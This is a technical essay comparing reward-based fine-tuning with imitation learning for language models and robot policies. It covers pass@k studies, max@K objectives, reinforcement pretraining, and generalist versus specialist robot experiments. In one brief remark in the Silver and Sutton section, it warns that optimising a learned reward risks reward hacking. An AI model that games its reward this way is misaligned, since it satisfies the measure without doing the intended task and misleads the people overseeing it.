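Fine-tuning with reward makes language models much more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets them solve problems they could not solve at all before. The current debate began with Yue, Chen and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), which compared models by pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. According to Qu's summary in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), the reward-trained models did substantially better with one attempt, but the original models often caught up when both had enough attempts.

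On this view, reward only makes rare successes common. If training raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 5 to 80 per cent, the chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts rises only from 96 to almost 100 per cent.

Recent evidence for this view comes from factual recall, where reasoning plays little part. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models for answering questions correctly without writing out any reasoning, and removed test questions about the same facts as the training questions. Accuracy on the Natural Questions benchmark rose from 21 to 34 per cent for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and from 30 to 46 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models often did as well in one or two attempts as the original models did in 16 or 32, but the gap between them had narrowed substantially by 256 attempts. Training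 had mostly made the models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce.

The same study shows why it is hard to tell whether a model can "already produce" an answer. Yang and colleagues took test questions that the original model got wrong with its most probable answer, and sampled 128 further answers to each. If 9 to 16 of these were correct, the trained model answered the question correctly about 52 per cent of the time. If none was correct, the trained model was still right 6 to 13 per cent of the time. Even in those cases, the model probably had the facts from pretraining, because they were not in the training questions and sampling can miss rare answers. An answer with a probability of 1 in 500 will fail to appear in 128 samples 77 per cent of the time.

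Questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 samples were the most useful to train on. Training on these alone produced 83 per cent of the gain from the full dataset, compared with 31 per cent for questions that the model usually got right. The model produced a few correct answers during training, and the reward reinforced them. But on SimpleQA, where the original models answered only about 4 to 5 per cent of questions correctly, training with the reward produced no meaningful improvement.

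Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) present evidence for the opposite view in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters and trained its intermediate checkpoints directly with a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems. For a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens, this raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, from about 2 to about 18 per cent. Pass@8 and pass@32 also rose significantly, so the model could solve more problems within 32 attempts than before.

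Results differed under the usual order of training, in which the model first cloned one correct solution to each problem and then trained on reward. The reward stage still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. The researchers suggest that because the model had already seen solutions to the same problems, reward refined those instead of leading it to find others. A less dramatic explanation is that reward had less to add because cloning had already raised pass@32 considerably. For checkpoints from 10 billion tokens onwards, both routes ended with similar pass@32 scores.

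Part of the direct gain may also come from learning how to present an answer. The early checkpoints could not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers tested them with eight worked examples in the prompt. They tested the fine-tuned models without examples, but fine-tuning had also rewarded correct formatting.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they test up to different numbers of attempts. Bansal and colleagues say reward expands a model's abilities when it raises pass@$k$ for large $k$, and their largest $k$ is 32. In the factual study, the trained models were also ahead at 32 attempts, and still ahead at 64, so by that standard reward expanded their abilities too. Yang and colleagues conclude instead that reward only made existing knowledge easier to reach, because they tested up to 256 attempts.

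Qu argues that the answer varies because the effect of reward depends on what the model can do beforehand. To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both. The models in the table could all do each operation alone almost perfectly, but they had seen different numbers of examples that combined the two. Qu then trained each model with the same reward for a fully correct sequence of steps.

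| Model | Combined examples seen | Pass@1 before → after (%) | Pass@64 before → after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2 → 86.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 50.0 |

The first row shows that knowing every step isn't enough if the model never puts the steps together. With 100 examples that combined the steps, Qwen3 occasionally succeeded, and reward-based fine-tuning then increased both measures. With 300 examples, the model could already solve most problems, so most of the improvement was in pass@1, as expected under the original view.

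Before reward training, Gemma had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once. Those few successes were enough to start learning that carried over to the test problems. Pass@$k$ on a test set can therefore underestimate how much a model can learn from reward training, because successes on related problems also contribute. This toy task has known steps and exact checking, so results may differ in mathematics or robot control. Qu also acknowledges that the experiments do not yet show that testing individual skills improves predictions beyond measuring how often the model produces full solutions.

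I think the evidence supports a practical version of the coverage requirement. Reward-based fine-tuning works only if the model has some successes on the training tasks, but the resulting skill can then extend to tasks on which the model had no observed success. Developers won't run a million attempts on a task, so it makes little difference to them whether the base model could have found the same solution that way.

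### Rewarding the best of several attempts

If fine-tuning narrows a model's behaviour, the objective itself may be responsible. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of one attempt and has no reason to preserve alternatives. A developer who plans to sample several answers and check them can instead maximise the expected reward of the best one:

$$J^K(\theta)=\mathbb E_{a_1,\dots,a_K\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\max_{k\le K} r(a_k)\Big].$$

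When the reward is 1 or 0, the expected highest reward among $K$ samples is pass@$K$, the probability that at least one sample is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the gradient of pass@$K$ is the gradient of $p$ multiplied by $K(1-p)^{K-1}$. For $K=8$, this factor is about 111 times larger at $p=0.02$ than at $p=0.5$, so training concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves.

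In the two-route example, suppose the driver can make two trips and keep only the better payoff. If the policy takes A with probability $p$, the expected result is $8+2p-4.75p^2$, which is highest at $p\approx0.21$. Taking A occasionally helps because a payoff of 12 raises the result above 8, while a bad trip leaves it at 8 if the other trip was by B. However, the average payoff of a single trip falls from 8 to 6.9. The objective therefore suits a model that writes several programs for a computer to test, but it is a poor choice for a robot that has one chance to pour the coffee.

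*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of training less noisy. An earlier method, PKPO, scores each answer by how much it improves on the best of $K-1$ others. That score is never negative, so PKPO never penalises an answer, even a useless one. The paper's method, MaxPO, subtracts from each score an average calculated without that answer, which makes the scores in each batch add up to zero. Compared with PKPO, it cut the variance of the gradient by 77.4 per cent on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Across five mathematics benchmarks, it improved average pass@256 by 2.4 per cent on that model and by 5.2 per cent on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These are gains over another reward-trained model, so they don't show how far either model went beyond its original abilities.

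### Putting reward into pretraining

Bansal and colleagues' direct experiments on checkpoints also bear on when to introduce reward. Reward training could help after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, far fewer than a standard rule of thumb recommends for a model of this size. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, the results were fragile, and some runs with different random seeds failed to improve. On GSM8K, direct reward training from 10 billion tokens onward matched the usual sequence of cloning and then reward training, even though it used no worked solutions.

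On harder competition problems, direct reward training did less well than cloning. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters raised its starting score but not its gain from reward training. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining increased that gain substantially. Checkpoints with a higher pass@$k$ before fine-tuning generally had a higher pass@$k$ afterwards, so developers can test checkpoints with little compute before starting reward training.

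Good demonstrations can still provide coverage that practice does not. The training set contained an average of 23 correct solutions per problem, and cloning all of them beat direct reward training on pass@8 and pass@32. But cloning lowered average scores on benchmarks unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points, while reward training left them almost unchanged. Averaging a cloning update and a reward update at every step gave the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint tested among methods with one solution per problem. It also preserved the other abilities, but its pass@1 was lower.

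More ambitious proposals change the pretraining objective itself. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (RPT), by Dong and colleagues (2025), the model writes out some reasoning before it predicts the next token of ordinary text, and earns a reward if the prediction is correct. *RLP*, by Hatamizadeh and colleagues (2026), rewards the reasoning $c$ by how much it helps to predict the actual next token $y$ after the text $x$:

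$$r(c)=\log p(y\mid x,c)-\log p(y\mid x).$$

Neither method needs a person or a program to check answers, because the text supplies the next token. Reward can therefore be used on far more data than mathematics problems with known solutions. Dong and colleagues report better next-token prediction and a stronger starting point for later reinforcement learning, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues report higher scores on mathematics and science tests.

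However, both methods reward prediction, not doing a task well. Suppose the text records which route each driver took, and nothing in it distinguishes one trip from another. A reward for correct guesses is highest when the model always predicts route A, and a policy that acted on this prediction would earn 3. RLP's logarithmic reward is highest when the model predicts the drivers' own 80/20 split, and a policy that chose routes in those proportions would earn 4, the same as the clone. Reasoning can help a model predict what a skilled person would do next, and it may improve coverage for later fine-tuning, but the preference for route B still has to come from a reward that depends on the payoff.

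## Testing whether a generalist beats training on one task's reward

When a pretrained model does well after fine-tuning with reward, the credit could belong to the pretraining, the reward or both. Separating them takes four agents that learn the same task:

| | Learns the task from demonstrations | Learns the task from reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pretraining | Clone trained from scratch | Classical specialist |
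| Broad pretraining | Fine-tuned clone | Generalist fine-tuned with reward |

Two agents in the same column differ only in pretraining, and two in the same row differ only in how they learn the task. A fine-tuned clone and a classical specialist differ in both. π0.7 and the reward-trained specialists it was compared with are all in the bottom row, so that comparison could not show what pretraining contributed.

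### Making the comparison fair

All four agents need the same sensors, and agents in the same column need the same demonstrations or the same number of practice attempts. Some test tasks should be absent from pretraining, because otherwise the generalist will have practised all of them.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute pretrained a diffusion policy on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, fine-tuned it on single tasks, and compared it with policies trained from scratch on the same task data. The comparison was unusually careful. The people running the robots didn't know which policy they were testing. They tested the policies in random order and used an image overlay to put the objects back in the same places each time. Each policy got 50 attempts at each real task and 200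 at each simulated one.

Pretraining helped most when conditions changed. On 16 simulated tasks that had been part of pretraining, the fine-tuned model was clearly better than policies trained from scratch on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 when the researchers altered the scenes. On five new and difficult simulated tasks, it needed less than 30 per cent of the task data to match the policies trained from scratch. On a real task, setting a breakfast table, it did better with 15 per cent of the demonstrations than the policy trained from scratch did with all of them.

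Fine-tuning sometimes reduced performance. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded in only 33.5 per cent of attempts, and in 89 of 200 attempts the robot never left its starting position. The team's error estimates account for random variation between attempts but not between training runs, so a second training run might not have had this problem.

A baseline trained from scratch can also show that pretraining made little difference. *DexJoCo* (2026) compared five policies on 11 simulated tasks for robot hands. The pretrained π0.5 had the highest success rate overall, but a policy trained from scratch with about 100 million parameters performed comparably.

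The cost of pretraining belongs in a separate column, because the developer pays it once and can spread it over many tasks. If pretraining takes $C$ hours of data, a new task takes $c_s$ hours from scratch and $c_g$ hours after pretraining, then the generalist saves data overall once the number of tasks exceeds

$$n=\frac{C}{c_s-c_g}.$$

If each task takes 10 hours of data from scratch and 3 after pretraining, the TRI team's 1,700 hours of pretraining data break even after about 243 tasks. Computation has a separate break-even point, and an hour of data from a cheap wearable device isn't equivalent to an hour on a robot.

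### What the usual measures miss

**Prediction loss** takes little compute and no robot to measure, so developers can track it throughout pretraining. But a worse policy can have a lower loss. In the example of the robot and the post, a policy that always outputs 0 hits the post but has a squared error of 1. A policy that samples $-1$ or $+1$ avoids the post, but half of its choices differ from the recording by 2, so its average squared error is 2.

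Success rate measures what the user wants, but it gives a near miss the same score as an attempt in which the robot never moved. The TRI team therefore also counted the intermediate steps each attempt completed. On their hardest tasks, where most attempts failed, this count showed differences between policies that success rates could not.

Estimating a success rate precisely also takes many attempts. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 80.5 to 95.9 per cent for a robot that succeeds in 90 per cent of 70 attempts. With 1,030 attempts, the interval narrows to between 88.0 and 91.8 per cent.

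A robot that succeeds less often can still complete more tasks if it works faster. One that succeeds 99 per cent of the time and takes two minutes per attempt completes about 30 tasks an hour, while one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and takes one minute completes 54. The slower robot may still be the better choice if each failure breaks a phone.

**Normalised return** puts tasks with different reward scales on a common scale, like Gato's:

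$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{J(\pi)-J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{expert}}-J_{\text{random}}}.$$

The result depends on which policy is used as the expert. In the two-route example, a random driver earns 5.5, the best policy earns 8 and the behaviour clone earns 4. With the best policy as the expert, the clone scores $-60$. If the developer uses the recorded drivers as the experts instead, the best policy scores $-167$, because those drivers earn less than a random one. For Gato, a score of 100 mostly meant matching the experts it was trained to imitate.

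A model's average score depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* notes that GPT-6 Astra could have lost its first place on RoboDojo if the benchmark had included a few more precision tasks. Physical tests are also slow. Pantograph took a day and a half to run 160 trials with six robots. Almost nobody outside the leading American robotics companies has evaluated those companies' best models, so most of the evidence about the models comes from the companies themselves.

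### GEN-0 and GEN-1

Generalist has published the most striking figures of this kind. Generalist's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, compares three models on three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining (%) | GEN-0 (%) | GEN-1 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |
| Average | 19 | 64 | 99 |

The first model is a version of GEN-0 trained from scratch, so the rise from 19 to 64 per cent is good evidence that pretraining helps on these tasks. The rise from 64 to 99 per cent is harder to interpret because GEN-1 had more pretraining data and computation, and Generalist also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model. Among the four agents, this last step moves from the bottom left towards the bottom right, but it also changes the pretraining.

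The comparison does not include a classical specialist. GEN-1 used only about an hour of robot data per task, which is very little for a model trained from scratch, so the 19 per cent is weak evidence of how well such a model could do with more data or with reward.

The post doesn't state how many attempts produced each percentage, but it shows the robot servicing vacuums more than 200 times in a row, folding 200 boxes and packing 100 phones without intervention. A robot with a true success rate of 98.5 per cent would manage 200 in a row only about 5 per cent of the time, so the vacuum and box streaks support a figure near 99 per cent, unless the company picked them from a longer record that included failures. Generalist also says some other tasks it tried don't reach this level.

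GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0 take about 34 seconds on identical boxes, measured from the first touch to the finished fold. Generalist says GEN-1 can work faster than its demonstrations, partly because it learns from its own experience.

The case for further scaling rests on the earlier model. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes pretraining on 270,000 hours of people handling objects. The researchers pretrained models on different amounts of this data, fine-tuned each one on 16 sets of tasks, and found that the error in predicting the next action followed a power law:

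$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $D$ is the amount of pretraining data and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to each set of tasks. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by 21 per cent. Size mattered too. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

Since the power law describes only prediction error, Generalist also ran blind tests on real robots, with no overlap between the pretraining and fine-tuning data. More pretraining raised the success rate when the models had only 5.6 hours of task data. The highest success rates, up to 99 per cent in some cases, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task data. GEN-0 could therefore already be very reliable at some tasks, and much of GEN-1's advance may be that it needs less data to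 reach that reliability.

Generalist also found that average prediction error alone didn't determine which pretrained model was the best starting point. It measured reverse KL divergence too, which is low when a model samples actions that are likely under the data. Models with low values on both measures tended to do better after further cloning. Models with high prediction error but low reverse KL tended to keep several alternative behaviours, which, consistent with the theory of coverage, can help later reinforcement learning.

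Adaptation has since come to require much less data and training. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026) reports an average success rate of 59 per cent on ten short tasks when the model got a single demonstration as input and no further training. Ten updates on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83 per cent. These rates are too low for most commercial use, but no classical reinforcement learner could be expected to learn ten new manipulation tasks from minutes of data each.

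### Whether reward training transfers

Training a specialist on one task's reward could also teach it skills that help with other tasks. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* with two Qwen2.5 language models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model with reward in one of five text environments and tested it in all five. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), questions answered with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI).

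These are the scores out of 100 for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
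| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The model gained 41 points on average in the environment where it trained and 3.4 in the others, where the smaller model gained 3.3. Training on search questions helped considerably with shopping, probably because both require writing good queries and picking out the relevant results.

Training in BabyAI reduced the larger model's shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI's interface, which lists the available actions at every step. They found that the agent came to rely on this list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's shopping score from 15.3 to 28.4.

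Transfer was much stronger within an environment. When the larger model trained only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training in several environments one after another worked about as well as training in all of them together, usually with little forgetting. A model trained first on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than one trained on TextCraft alone, and kept almost all of its WebShop score.

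Drone racing shows how narrow a specialist can become. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports that policies trained with reward on one track effectively memorised a single flight path. When the researchers added a gate on the path the drone already flew, the drone passed through it and then crashed. On unseen tracks, a policy trained on many tracks scored 0.165, compared with 0.0003 for the single-track policy. Both policies were trained by reinforcement learning, so the difference came from how that training was done, including the range of tracks, rather than from imitation.

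The same holds for pretrained robot policies. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, let a generalist practise many tasks and pooled the attempts. They compared three ways of using them:

- cloning the successful attempts;
- training a critic to choose among actions that the unchanged policy proposes;
- training the policy itself to produce actions that the critic scores highly.

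Performance on unseen tasks, including those with new scenes and types of object, improved as the training tasks became more numerous and varied. Both methods with a critic transferred substantially better than cloning successful attempts, and training the policy against the critic worked best. Korniak and colleagues also found that the training tasks had to require a wide variety of solutions. Reward can therefore improve a generalist's performance across tasks, but practice on one task is unlikely to do so.

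### A case where specialists still win

Specialising has no downside when the aim is to do one known task as well as possible. *UniDex-ViTac* (2026) used reinforcement learning in simulation to train ten specialists, each to handle one object with a robot hand, and then trained a single generalist on the specialists' successful attempts. The generalist succeeded in 68.3 per cent of attempts, while the specialists averaged 94.3 per cent.

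The specialists had information about the simulated state that a real robot would lack, so this gap overstates the advantage of specialising. Another comparison in the same study avoids this problem, because the researchers trained one agent on all ten objects with the same inputs, reward and network settings as the specialists. It trained for 10,000 updates, as many as the ten specialists combined, but finished at only 56.0 per cent. Learning the objects together was harder than learning them separately, even with the same objective.

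Some of a specialist's advantage can come from specialising, without any reward. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) compares one model for 100 robot tasks with a set of models that each trained on a subset of them. The shared model succeeded 27.2 per cent of the time and the set of specialised models 40.6 per cent. The researchers used earlier test results to assign each task to a model, which may account for part of the gain. To find out how much reward adds, a comparison therefore needs a specialist trained by behavioural cloning as well as one trained on reward.

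### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

Researchers draw two different lessons from this evidence about how agents will improve. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitating people can make an agent competent at many things but probably not superhuman at the most important ones. Their reasons are that developers are using up the high-quality human data that can still improve a strong model, and that no human record contains discoveries people haven't made yet.

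Silver and Sutton also object to rewards based on people's opinions of an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. If the drivers in the two-route example rated each other's choices and most preferred route A, an agent trained on their ratings would learn to take A and earn 3, while an agent rewarded with the actual payoff would learn to take B and earn 8. Silver and Sutton call rewards that come from the environment, such as this payoff, "grounded". Their own examples include exam results for a teaching assistant and heart rate for a fitness coach.

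Their main example is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems in formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. They expect that future agents will learn continually over months or years, and that data from experience will eventually far exceed human data. Harvey reported in *Watch Once, Learn Fast* (August 2026) that Sutton had repeated the argument that the next leap will come from agents that keep learning.

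Silver and Sutton acknowledge that reinforcement learning's great successes, such as chess and Go, came in settings with simulators and precisely defined rewards, and that those agents did not go on to solve open-ended problems. They propose that users' feedback could adjust how the reward combines signals from the environment, which would also let people correct a bad reward. But the agent would then be optimising a learned reward, which risks reward hacking.

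Their premise that progress from supervised learning on human data was slowing looks weaker in robotics than in language. GEN-1.5's prediction error was still falling after more than eight months of pretraining, and robotics companies are still collecting far more data than they had before.

### Vedder's case for imitation followed by simulation

Vedder expects robotics to develop the way language models did. Developers first trained language models to imitate huge amounts of web text, then improved the data, and then added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Vedder says that most of the computation for training language models now goes into the last stage, while robotics is still between the first two stages.

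The argument for adding a reward for the final result is that it penalises two faults that imitation leaves behind. A model that doesn't know an answer can lower its expected loss by guessing confidently, because a guess often resembles the right answer more than "I don't know" does. It can also treat its own earlier mistakes as evidence, as in Ortega and colleagues' experiments. People could instead correct a robot's mistakes by hand, but Vedder considers doing this for every new task untenable.

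Because practice on real robots is slow, Vedder predicts that the winning method will be "real to sim to real", in which developers reconstruct real situations in a conventional simulator, train the robot there with reward, and transfer what it learned to the real robot. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a commercial system that turns one physical task into many controllable simulated versions. World Labs sells this approach, so its optimism is not independent evidence for Vedder's prediction.

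The main difficulty with training in simulation is physical accuracy. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* contrasts walking with hammering. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation and transferred the policy to a real robot without changes. This worked largely because the floor does not move. A hammer moves in the hand, and small errors in the simulated forces can produce a technique that fails in reality. Ropes and half-full glasses are even harder to simulate. If most useful manipulation resembles hammering, reinforcement learning in simulation will help robots much less than reinforcement learning helped language models, because mathematics problems need no simulated physics.

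### Measurements that would separate the positions

On both views, imitation alone is not enough, and reward has to take the agent further. Human data is also an acceptable starting point on both, since even AlphaProof began with human proofs. The views differ on how long that starting point matters, and on whether experience should come mainly from a simulator before deployment or from the agent's continuing interaction with the world.

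A chess experiment offers a way to measure the first of these. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They varied how much computation went into each stage. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of computation for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as total computation grew.

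That trend is consistent with both positions, but the continued effect of the human data is more informative. With the same amount of reinforcement learning, models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles on the first attempt, and models trained on more games also improved faster. If experience eventually makes the starting point irrelevant, as it did for AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games, the models' performance should converge. Shen and colleagues can't show whether this happens because they mostly measured performance before improvement levels off. Continuing reinforcement learning from weak and strong checkpoints until both stop improving would test this.

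For robots, the most useful test would be to give two copies of the same pretrained model equal budgets for practice, one in simulation and one on real hardware, and compare them on real tasks ranging from walking to hammering and pouring. If the copy trained in simulation did as well on hammering as on walking, that would strongly support Vedder. A second test would stop one robot's learning when it goes into service and let an identical robot keep learning from reward for several months. If Silver and Sutton are right, the performance gap between the two should widen, especially on jobs that nobody had thought to simulate.
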